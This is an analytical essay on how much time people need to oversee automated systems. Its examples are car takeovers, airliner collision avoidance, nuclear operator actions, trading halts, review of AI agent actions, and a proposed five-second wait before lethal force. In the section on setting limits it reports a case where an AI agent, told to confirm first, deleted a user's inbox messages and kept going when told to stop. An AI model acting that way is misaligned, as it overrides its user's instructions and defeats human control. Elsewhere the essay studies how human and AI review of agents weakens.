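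In the example, the 163 metres needed for braking correspond to 4.5 seconds of travel at full speed. Adding the 2-second margin gives a buffer of 6.5 seconds, which is close to the average from the studies. But a designer who subtracted the 4.5 seconds from the time available and then added a 6-second buffer would count the braking twice.

### Why a first movement does not prove understanding

A driver can turn the wheel by 2 degrees while sitting up, or press the brake because an alarm startled them. Researchers infer that the first sufficiently large movement is a conscious input, but they do not measure what the driver understands.

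Takeover time is probably a poor measure of how well a driver understands the situation. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers who have little time tend to take over sooner but drive worse, and they sometimes overreact.

Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. In the worked example, 97% of drivers would make an input in that time. But one study in the review found that drivers had low situation awareness with a seven-second budget, and another concluded that seven seconds might be too short for most drivers in real handovers.

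An experimenter can test whether drivers understand the situation by varying the scene so that the same alert requires different actions. For example, the closed lane could be on the left or the right, and the next lane could have a lorry or a gap. Drivers who are only reacting to the alarm will tend to do the same thing every time. The experimenter can then measure how long each driver takes to begin the first correct action and use those times in the calculation.

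Measures of driving after the takeover can also mislead. Some researchers treat a takeover as good if the car always stayed several seconds away from a collision, but a driver can achieve this by braking so abruptly that the passengers are thrown forward. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures of takeover quality in the literature and no agreed standard. They recommend combining measurements of the car's movements with measurements of the driver.

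### Too little time and too much

Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. Lengthening a budget that is too short for the driver makes the takeover safer and more comfortable. Beyond a certain point, extra time adds little safety, and the overall outcome gets slightly worse. The curve is qualitative, and they propose simulator experiments to measure it.

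Some drivers may ignore a very early alert as a false alarm. Long budgets can also make drivers less alert and needlessly shorten the time the car drives itself. But "outcome" here includes comfort and efficiency, and Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high as the budget grows. A budget that is too long mostly causes annoyance, unless drivers stop taking the alerts seriously, while one that is too short can cause a crash. So a designer who is unsure should usually choose the longer time and say in the alert what lies ahead.

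Researchers recommend allowing between 5 and 15 seconds for a handover, and their recommendations differ partly because their studies had different aims. One study that wanted handovers to be efficient as well as safe found 10 seconds acceptable. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds over 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. One study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

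Drivers taking over tend to use more time when they have it, as in head-on conflicts, so the designer has to test people again with the calculated window.

Liang and colleagues argue for adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current situation and adds a buffer. The best-tested predictors are where the driver is looking and whether their hands and feet are ready, while signals such as heart rate are less reliable. The danger is that the car may underestimate how long a slow driver needs. A cautious design would use the prediction to give some drivers more time, but never less than a fixed minimum.

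### Ten seconds in a car

Rules for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants already contain windows of this kind, but the times do different jobs.

| Setting | Time | What it does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | At least 10 s | Makes the car wait before it starts to stop itself | A fixed figure, with no derivation in the clause |
| Airliner, first command to climb or descend | 5 s | Sets a deadline for the pilot | An assumption in the software that times the command |
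| Airliner, stronger or reversed command | 2.5 s | Sets a deadline for the pilot | An assumed response with a sharper manoeuvre |
| Nuclear plant, manual actions during a fire | At least twice the demonstrated time | Tests whether the plant can rely on its operators | Demonstrations and an expert panel |

The ten seconds for cars is the minimum time the system must allow the driver, while the five seconds for pilots is the maximum time they may take to respond. The pilots' limit is therefore not evidence that ten seconds is too long for drivers.

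The United Nations regulation, which has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020), requires the alert to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition. The clause that sets the ten-second wait gives no reason for that number, but it is plausible because it falls in the middle of the range that researchers recommend. In the worked example, more than 99% of drivers would make an input within ten seconds, but a driver at the 99th percentile would have only 0.7 seconds left to understand the situation.

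The regulation requires more than ten seconds' warning of events that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway. The alert must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 520 metres during the ten-second wait and the stop. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks that the car did not know about, the alert must come as soon as the car detects it, so the sensors limit how early the warning can be.

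Other clauses make it more likely that the driver will notice the alert and can respond. Any film on the car's built-in screen must stop when the alert begins. The car must also monitor signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. But the car can take up to 30 seconds to conclude that a driver is unavailable, and then another 15 trying to rouse them before it must issue the takeover alert. If roadworks appear during those 45 seconds, the driver may be asleep, and takeover times measured in people who were awake will not apply.

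### Five seconds in a cockpit

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and can tell the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) asks pilots to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of the first command. If the system strengthens or reverses its command, they have 2.5 seconds to respond. By then they are already manoeuvring, and there is less time left before the aircraft meet.

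These times are short partly because the system usually warns the pilots about the other aircraft 10 to 15 seconds before it issues a command, so they have time to look for the aircraft and get ready. The command also specifies which way to go, so the pilots don't have to work that out. The FAA wants an "instinctive, immediate reaction" and acknowledges that pilots may not be able to judge in real time whether the threat is valid. Five seconds is therefore a time for a trained response, and would be a poor guide for a task in which people have to check the machine's judgement.

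The five seconds is a design assumption. According to Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, the software times its commands for a pilot who responds after five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g. It issues them 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are due to be closest, depending on altitude.

Responding five seconds later can more than halve the height a pilot gains before two aircraft are closest. A typical command is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and an aircraft accelerating at 0.25 g needs about three seconds to reach that rate from level flight. With 15 seconds' warning, a pilot who starts after five seconds will have climbed about 210 feet when the aircraft are closest, compared with about 85 feet for one who starts after ten.

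In practice, many pilots do not follow the command. Londner and Moss cite an American study of radar data in which pilots complied with 41% of commands to climb and 59% of commands to descend. The study defined compliance generously, since an aircraft only had to reach 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, three times the delay the software assumes.

Failing to comply is not always dangerous. Pilots may ignore a command if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it. In another study, 51% of commands came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. But because compliance is low, timing alone cannot guarantee success.

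Londner and Moss used 80,955 encounters to model which commands pilots follow. The main influences included whether the command reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, how far away the other aircraft was, and whether the two were approaching parallel runways. They then used the model to simulate dangerous encounters and found that standard assumptions about pilots may underestimate the risk of collision. They could not test the five-second delay because most of the radars recorded each aircraft's position only about every 4.6 seconds.

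### Minutes in a nuclear plant

Designers of nuclear plants use response times to decide which tasks they can leave to people. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) has published standards for this since at least the 1980s. *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set out how to find the minimum time to allow for an operator's action, and when a plant needed automatic equipment or a new design instead. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) covered actions after events that shut the reactor down automatically. Its times were deliberately longer than operators were expected to need. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how plants should validate their times and keep track of them.

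The NRC considered setting a time criterion of its own. *Item B-17* records that NRC staff identified the issue in 1978 and estimated the benefits in 1982. They assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period soon after an accident began and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. In 2000, the NRC closed the matter without new requirements because plants had improved their training and emergency procedures.

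Plants therefore have some freedom to choose their own times, but they must justify them. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes what went wrong at the Salem plant. After a small break in the cooling system, operators had to take more than ten manual actions to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. In 1996, the plant changed its procedures, which left less time for the switch, and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes.

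The NRC found that the plant lacked adequate evidence for the hardest case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews were never tested on it. The analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes and the time needed to correct them.

NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers the actions operators must take outside the control room during a fire. It defines an action as feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

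A demonstration without a real fire will usually be too fast. Smoke, water on the floor, locked doors and stiff valves can slow people down, and some people are less comfortable than others in breathing apparatus. In 2004, the NRC asked a panel of experts how much extra time to allow. In one test case, operators had to protect a cooling system by starting one set of equipment, shutting down another, pulling circuit breakers and closing a valve by hand. The demonstration time was 24 minutes, including five to detect and locate the fire. The six panel members thought the same work would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. They disagreed most about closing the valve, which took four minutes in the demonstration and which they expected to take from 5 to 14.

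The panel raised the total from 32 minutes to between 43 and 60 for a harder version, in which three valves had closed by themselves and an operator had to reopen them. Allowing more time for correcting mistakes, the members agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. They intended the doubling for a rule that the NRC later abandoned, and it depended on a demanding demonstration in which operators started from distant parts of the plant and the crew was not specially prepared.

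Doubling is a reasonable margin for a long procedure that trained crews carry out from written instructions. It would not be enough for the drivers in the worked example, because 7% of them would still be late if given 5.5 seconds, twice their mean takeover time.

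## Choosing an arrangement when the time is too short

The driver approaching the closed lane had 5.8 seconds but, by the calculation, needed 8.2. Driving at 110 km/h instead of 130 would solve the problem. It would shorten the stopping distance from 163 metres to 117 and give the driver about 8.5 seconds. The designer could keep the same sensors and make the system unavailable above 110 km/h.

An airliner on its take-off run cannot slow down to give the pilot time to think, and a company may not want to slow down software that takes thousands of actions an hour. In such cases, the designer has to compare the mistakes people and machines would make, and decide what a machine may do without human approval.

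### Inagaki's model of a take-off

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) describes a way to choose whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer estimates how often each would miss a real failure and how often each would respond to a false one. The designer then weights these errors by how serious they are and how common failures are, and picks the option with the smaller expected loss.

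Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a related model for a decision with a deadline. In it, an engine fails while an airliner is speeding along the runway, and the pilot has to stop or take off. The rule is to stop below a speed called V1 and to continue once the aircraft has reached it. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to stop.

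In the model, the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can also misread the situation or hesitate, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure. The consequences of a wrong or late decision depend on the circumstances. Inagaki proved that under these assumptions the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between these speeds, who should have it depends on the situation.

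Better displays help, but in experiments they did not, on their own, make people's decisions as accurate as switching authority between person and computer did. Cockpits, for example, show the message "Engine failure", which the pilot has to interpret because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki recommends displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead.

### How the machine's errors change the answer

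A car that detects danger can either warn the driver or brake by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare the two when the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. Their formulas amount to this:

Share of crashes prevented by a warning = *d* × *n* × *r*

Share of crashes prevented by automatic braking = *d* × *n*

Here *d* is the probability that the computer detects the danger, *n* is the probability that it correctly detects that the driver has not acted, and *r* is the probability that the driver responds to the warning in time. Because *r* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes. But the computer may detect a danger that does not exist. An unnecessary emergency stop is worse than an unnecessary warning, because another car may hit the braking car from behind.

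Some invented figures show how these effects balance. If *d* is 0.95 and *n* is 0.99, the computer responds to about 940 of every 1,000 real dangers. We assume drivers respond as in the worked example on takeovers, where 33% were too late with three seconds and 3% with seven. We count 20 unnecessary stops as one crash and leave out any harm from unnecessary warnings. The table gives the loss per 1,000 real dangers, measured in crashes.

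| Time the driver has | Warning | Automatic braking, 200 false alarms | Automatic braking, 2,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 370 | 70 | 160 |
| 7 seconds | 88 | 70 | 160 |

The less time people have to respond, the more false alarms a designer can accept from the machine. Automatic braking is better as long as the computer gives fewer false alarms than 20 × 940 × the share of drivers who respond too late. That limit is about 6,200 when drivers have three seconds and 560 when they have seven, so a computer that gives 2,000 false alarms is accurate enough for three seconds but not for seven.

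The number of false alarms also depends on when the computer has to decide. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting for more information can reduce false alarms, but a later warning leaves the driver less time. A car that brakes by itself can use the seconds the driver would have needed to gather that information. The example overstates the value of warnings in one respect, because drivers who receive many false ones may stop trusting them, which would lower *r*.

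### Five arrangements

Handing the task to a machine is only one way to deal with a short window.

| Arrangement | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts alone | Few misses and few false alarms in real use | People lose practice and awareness | The machine acts on a false reading or works against the person |
| A person authorises a class of actions in advance | Limits that software can enforce, and someone who answers for them | Preparation, and useful actions that the limits rule out | An action fits the limits but not their purpose |
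| The machine slows down or stops | A situation that can wait | Lost speed | The pause is too short to use, or the danger grows during it |
| The machine acts, and a person can reverse the result | A complete way to undo the action, and someone who checks in time | Results stay uncertain until the period ends | Nobody checks, or other people have already relied on the result |
| Nobody automates the function | A tolerable alternative | The benefit of the function | People turn to something worse |

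The case for letting a machine act alone is strongest when people fail to follow good advice. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany although both carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, explains that TCAS commanded one pilot to descend and the other to climb, but both descended. TCAS had no authority to take control of either aircraft. Some combat aircraft have a system with the authority to take control near the ground. It warns the pilot to pull up, and does so itself only if the pilot does not respond.

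But a machine that can override people can also work against them. Before a crash at Nagoya in 1994, a pilot trying to land unintentionally commanded the autopilot to climb. As he steered the aircraft down more firmly, the autopilot steered it up more strongly. MCAS caused a similar struggle on the 737 MAX, but there a false sensor reading triggered the system.

People also become worse at stepping in once they rely on a machine. In an experiment Inagaki describes, 20 students drove with a cruise control that alerted them when they had to brake hard themselves. When the alert failed to come after seven trials with correct alerts, they braked significantly later than before. Pritchett notes in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that most autonomous systems cannot detect their own limits and signal for help. Their supervisors have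 to wait for something to go wrong and then intervene at once, often in a situation they have rarely practised.

In an intermediate design, the system announces an action and gives a person a limited time to veto it. In a simulation of a burst tube in a nuclear plant, operators and automation finished the procedure soonest on average with this arrangement, but operators had less mental work when the machine acted and then informed them. If the veto period is shorter than the time the person needs to decide, their silence is not evidence of consent.

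Reversal gives people time to object after the system has acted. If a deleted file stays recoverable for 30 days, its owner has 30 days to object, however fast the deletion was. An email cannot be taken back once somebody has read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, recommends that requests for permission show whether the user could undo the action. This would help people save their attention for actions they cannot undo.

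### Trading halts and order delays

Stock exchanges have the longest experience of deliberately slowing machines down. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies late in the day. If the index falls 20%, the exchanges close until the next day. They also limit the prices of individual shares, typically to within 5% of the recent average for large companies. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for at least five minutes.

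These pauses are long enough for a trader to read the news, cancel an order or ring a client. A much shorter pause seems to have helped during the flash crash of May 2010. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover soon after trading resumed, though many individual shares kept falling. Traders could not have thought through what was happening in five seconds, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving new buy orders time to arrive. This is a single event, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause.

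The 15-minute halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index closed lower than its level at the halt on three of those days and higher on the fourth. These closing prices do not show whether the extra time improved people's decisions, because the news may have justified lower prices and the halts were meant to give people time rather than to keep prices up.

A badly chosen trigger can make people hurry. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the 7% limit about a minute after the first halt ended, apparently because traders rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and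 funds almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds when they could not see current prices for the shares the funds held.

Order delays are far too short to give people a decision window or let them supervise trading. The American exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds, less than a five-hundredth of a simple reaction time. This protects slower traders, because the exchange's computers can update prices before the fastest traders can take advantage of old ones. Who gains from a delay depends on which orders it applies to. When the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015, some orders were exempt, so the firms using them could withdraw an offer before a delayed order reached it.

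Exchanges can also reverse trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from prices shortly before. This didn't help someone who had sold at half the earlier price, because a 50% difference was too small to qualify.

### More actions than a reviewer can examine

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. Often none of these steps is urgent, but there are so many that people run out of time.

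*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each take one action a minute, or 1,200 actions an hour in total.

| Time per action | Actions one reviewer can examine in an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 4 |
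| 30 seconds | 120 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 40 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 100 |

To keep up, a single reviewer would have three seconds per action, enough to read about 12 words. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each action would fall behind by 1,170 actions an hour, and the backlog after eight hours would take another 312 hours to clear. Most of the agents' work stops if they have to wait for approval; otherwise, 97.5% of their actions go ahead without review.

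Even a reviewer with enough capacity for every request can keep an agent waiting. If requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from request to answer is L / (1 − u), where *L* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time in use. With two-minute reviews, the average is four minutes at 15 requests an hour, 20 minutes at 27 and an hour at 29. A time limit based only on the length of a review will therefore be too short when the reviewer is busy.

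Reviewers under this pressure seem to check less. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, 11,429 in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

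The longer wait includes the time the code spent in the queue, so it does not mean that people studied the code for longer. Yu and colleagues think reviewers became used to approving and looked less carefully. The agents may also have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. But the typical size of the changes stayed about the same, and approvals of code written by people fell over the same months. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

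Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners click through familiar requests and sometimes skip the review when they are short of time, so a long record of approvals may reflect habit rather than trust.

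Asking a person to review fewer actions can be safer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If a filter passes on only the 100 it rates riskiest, those might include eight of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer who catches 90% of those would stop about seven. A reviewer who has to check all 1,000 and catches only half of the dangerous ones would stop five. These figures are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. It did not test this on people, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

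*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise them. It recommends deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of reviewers and regular practice at the underlying work. These measures may improve each review, but most also take up reviewers' time, so the company has to reduce the number of reviews as well.

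A second AI model could do some of the checking, but the two models may make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a way to measure this overlap. Suppose the first model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of its actions, and the checker misses 10% of mistakes from other sources. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of actions will contain a dangerous mistake that the checker misses. If both learned from similar data, the checker might miss half of the first model's mistakes, which would raise the figure to 0.5%.

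### Setting the limits in advance

Prior authorisation removes the need for a person to review every action. For example, the crew works out *V1* before take-off, when they have time to consider the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. For agents, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes letting routine work go ahead within declared limits and stop for review at set points. The software can also request a review when an agent is uncertain, behaves unusually or runs up costs.

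The limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. A manager who lets agents refund up to £50 without asking may be thinking of one customer, but 1,200 such refunds an hour would cost £60,000. A daily maximum would prevent this. Software outside the agent has to enforce the limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

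Yan tested advance rules on 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on an AI model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

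People who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

This result is weaker evidence against prior authorisation than it first seems, because people seldom decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was running. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people approved 133 as they came up, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The experiment shows that giving people a form for setting limits does not make them decide in advance. It cannot show how well firm limits would work if they were set by a manager who knew the task and was accountable for the result.

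### Whether speed rules out human control

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people cannot directly supervise autonomous systems because the systems act faster than people can react and are often hard to understand. They still want people to keep control, and propose dividing authority by risk. AI could decide low-risk, routine matters alone, while people would make the final decision in high-risk ones such as robotic surgery.

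Ghanem would have people make more of their decisions before the machine starts. He cites a 2025 competition in which software had to find and repair security flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. He argues that people should still decide what a system must do, answer for the results and be able to stop it. In his view, how freely it may act in between should depend on how serious, reversible and urgent the action is, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker might be interfering.

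When the situation itself sets the deadline, as in a car crash or just before V1 (the takeoff decision speed), there is too little time for a person to approve the action. Risk alone is then a poor guide to who should decide. Firing an airbag is a high-risk action, but requiring a person to approve it would make the airbag useless. People therefore have to decide in advance, which works well only for events they can foresee.

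Speed is not a reason to leave people out of a decision when the machine could wait for them. An agent can delete a mailbox in a second, but the mailbox's owner rarely needs it gone that quickly. The designer can require a person's approval for rare, irreversible actions like this and let routine actions go ahead within limits.

The power to stop a system is useful mainly when harm builds up over many actions. If an agent wrongly deletes one file a second and its supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the owner loses 30 files. If a single command deletes them all, stopping the agent afterwards saves none of them. The supervisor also needs authority over every system involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that a company loses this authority when its agents deal with those of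 other organisations. The company can stop its own agents, but the others may carry on.

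## Testing a proposed minimum: five seconds before the use of lethal force

In April 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to set a minimum decision window for lethal force. After a machine recommended an attack, a weapon would have to wait at least five seconds before carrying it out, so that a person could understand the recommendation and reject it if it was wrong.

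The group's main concern is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, which gets stronger when they are short of time. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article about the same proposal, gives the invented example of an intelligence officer on a destroyer. A targeting system reports, with 94% confidence, that a hostile attack boat is approaching. She has time to read the percentage but not to ask whether the radio signal the system picked up comes from the boat in the satellite picture, and she approves the strike anyway.

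### What would have to wait

| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| An attack on people, vehicles, ships or aircraft | The weapon waits at least five seconds |
| The same attack, when the mission requires more speed | A commander may waive the wait but must notify Congress |
| Shooting down an incoming munition | The rule does not apply |

The excluded systems include Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells and mortar bombs. ARI gives two reasons for excluding them: physics sets the time available, and the target is a projectile already in flight.

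The rule would also make human approval the default, so a commander would need a reason to remove it. At present, people who want more human control have to argue for it. ARI wants suppliers to document an AI system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the military buys it.

A law would have to specify what happens if nobody responds within five seconds. ARI describes its proposal as keeping a human in the loop, so the weapon should not fire until someone approves. But a law that required only a five-second delay would also permit a weapon that fires without approval when the delay ends.

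ARI would count the five seconds from the machine's recommendation, so an operator who looks up after four seconds has one second left.

### Where the five seconds comes from

ARI bases its figure on research into driving and combat. It says that people need at least about three seconds to build minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds and then improves little. It sets an upper limit of ten seconds, beyond which waiting has real drawbacks.

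ARI's article puts five seconds in the middle of the range, three to seven seconds, where minimal judgement becomes possible, but its policy paper treats five seconds as the least time in which people can exercise any judgement at all. The policy paper's standard is much harder to reconcile with a threshold of three seconds.

### What the driving study measured

The figures of three and seven seconds come from *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), a study of 34 people aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university. Each person watched 24 animated videos of a three-lane motorway, as seen from a car in the middle lane. The videos lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each video, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster or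 at the same speed.

No video lasted five seconds, so the researchers did not measure how much people understand in that time.

People generally did better after longer videos, but some kinds of knowledge improved faster than others. The table gives the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual improvements. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and a negative number means people did slightly worse.

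| What people had to reproduce | 1 to 3 s | 3 to 7 s | 7 to 12 s | 12 to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Positions of the cars | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Relative speeds | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Overall layout | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Between three and seven seconds, the range ARI relies on, only viewers' grasp of the overall layout improved much. The differences between one video length and the next are uncertain, because videos of different lengths mostly showed different traffic. The general trend is more reliable, because when two groups watched videos with the same ending, the group with the longer video usually did better.

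Lu and colleagues concluded that people's knowledge of the number and positions of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their knowledge of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. This is a serious problem for the seven-second figure, because people need to know speeds to predict where things will go. ARI itself says an operator must be able to anticipate where a target or a friendly force is heading.

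The study also offers little support for three seconds as the least time in which people can understand a situation. The number appears in two places. People were better at putting cars in the correct lane after a three-second video than after a one-second video, but longer videos brought no further improvement. In an earlier pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over the car. They generally found 12 seconds sufficient, and the minimum was three. If that was the fastest response, ARI should have based its floor on the slower responses instead.

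Lu and colleagues warn that no single time suits all handovers, because the time drivers need depends heavily on the traffic. They think their results may underestimate that time, because their participants were young, probably had good spatial skills, knew a test was coming and had nothing else to do. But the small screen and the slow method of placing cars may have led to an overestimate, by making the task harder than looking around a real road.

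Other driving research partly supports a five-second minimum. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study by Mok and colleagues in which few drivers got through a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while drivers with five or eight seconds did much better. But in a study by Samuel and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as they did when driving themselves. In a later paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness.

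This evidence suggests that two seconds is too short for many drivers, and it gives some reason to doubt that five is enough for a distracted one. It is of very little use for judging how long people need to decide whether to use lethal force, because the people in the main study did not have to decide anything, and no machine gave them a recommendation that might be wrong. An operator may know exactly where every vehicle is and still not know whether one of them is carrying civilians.

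ARI acknowledges that it used driving studies because there is little research on the military task. Those studies are a reasonable starting point, but an experiment on the task itself could give a very different number.

### What the ten-second delay was

The ceiling comes from *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a study for the Canadian military. Twenty-four volunteers, research staff and students, played soldiers guarding a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures crossed the scene one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot the enemies and spare the friends. The volunteers could tell friend from enemy by the figure's weapon, uniform and walk, and by whether it was aiming a rifle.

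The volunteers could also open a map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. In the first and last rounds, the dots moved in real time. In the two middle rounds, they showed where the soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. The volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies in every round, but shot significantly more friendly soldiers when the map was out of date. Telling the volunteers about the delay did not help.

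The information was therefore delayed, but nobody had to wait ten seconds before shooting, so the result cannot show that doing so is harmful. Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", and they did not test any other delay. They did not analyse response times because they could not tell when a volunteer had first noticed a figure.

Designers of a compulsory wait can still learn from the experiment. If the screen freezes when the recommendation appears, the operator will be looking at information five seconds old by the time the weapon can fire, and a boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in that time. The display has to keep updating during the wait, and the operator has to be able to withdraw an approval if the situation changes.

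In another experiment in the same report, the volunteers hit more enemies and shot fewer soldiers on their own side when they had either a real-time map or a device on the rifle that identified friendly soldiers. Better information can therefore help people even without a minimum wait, and an identification device might prevent more mistaken killings than a few extra seconds would.

Neither of the studies behind ARI's number tested how often people with five seconds approve a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one.

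### The Tornado over Kuwait

ARI also relies on a real case. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radar.

According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and the missile's impact, which was too little time to question the machine. That is hard to reconcile with a proposed minimum of only five seconds. ARI replies that it does not claim five seconds would have saved the aircraft. It describes the rule as a floor that makes a solution possible, and commanders could require longer waits where there are many civilians, the target is ambiguous or a mistake would be hard to reverse.

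The official British account, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), says the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". They could not have had a minute if only ten seconds passed between detection and impact, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The British figure is more credible because the board of inquiry had witness statements from both countries, the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder. ARI cites *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a report by a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades. Hawley does not give a figure of ten seconds. He quotes a general who described operators' work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic", but the general was talking about the job in general.

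If the crew had about a minute, a five-second rule would have made no difference, because they had twelve times that long and still fired at a friendly aircraft. But the case does support a longer wait. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

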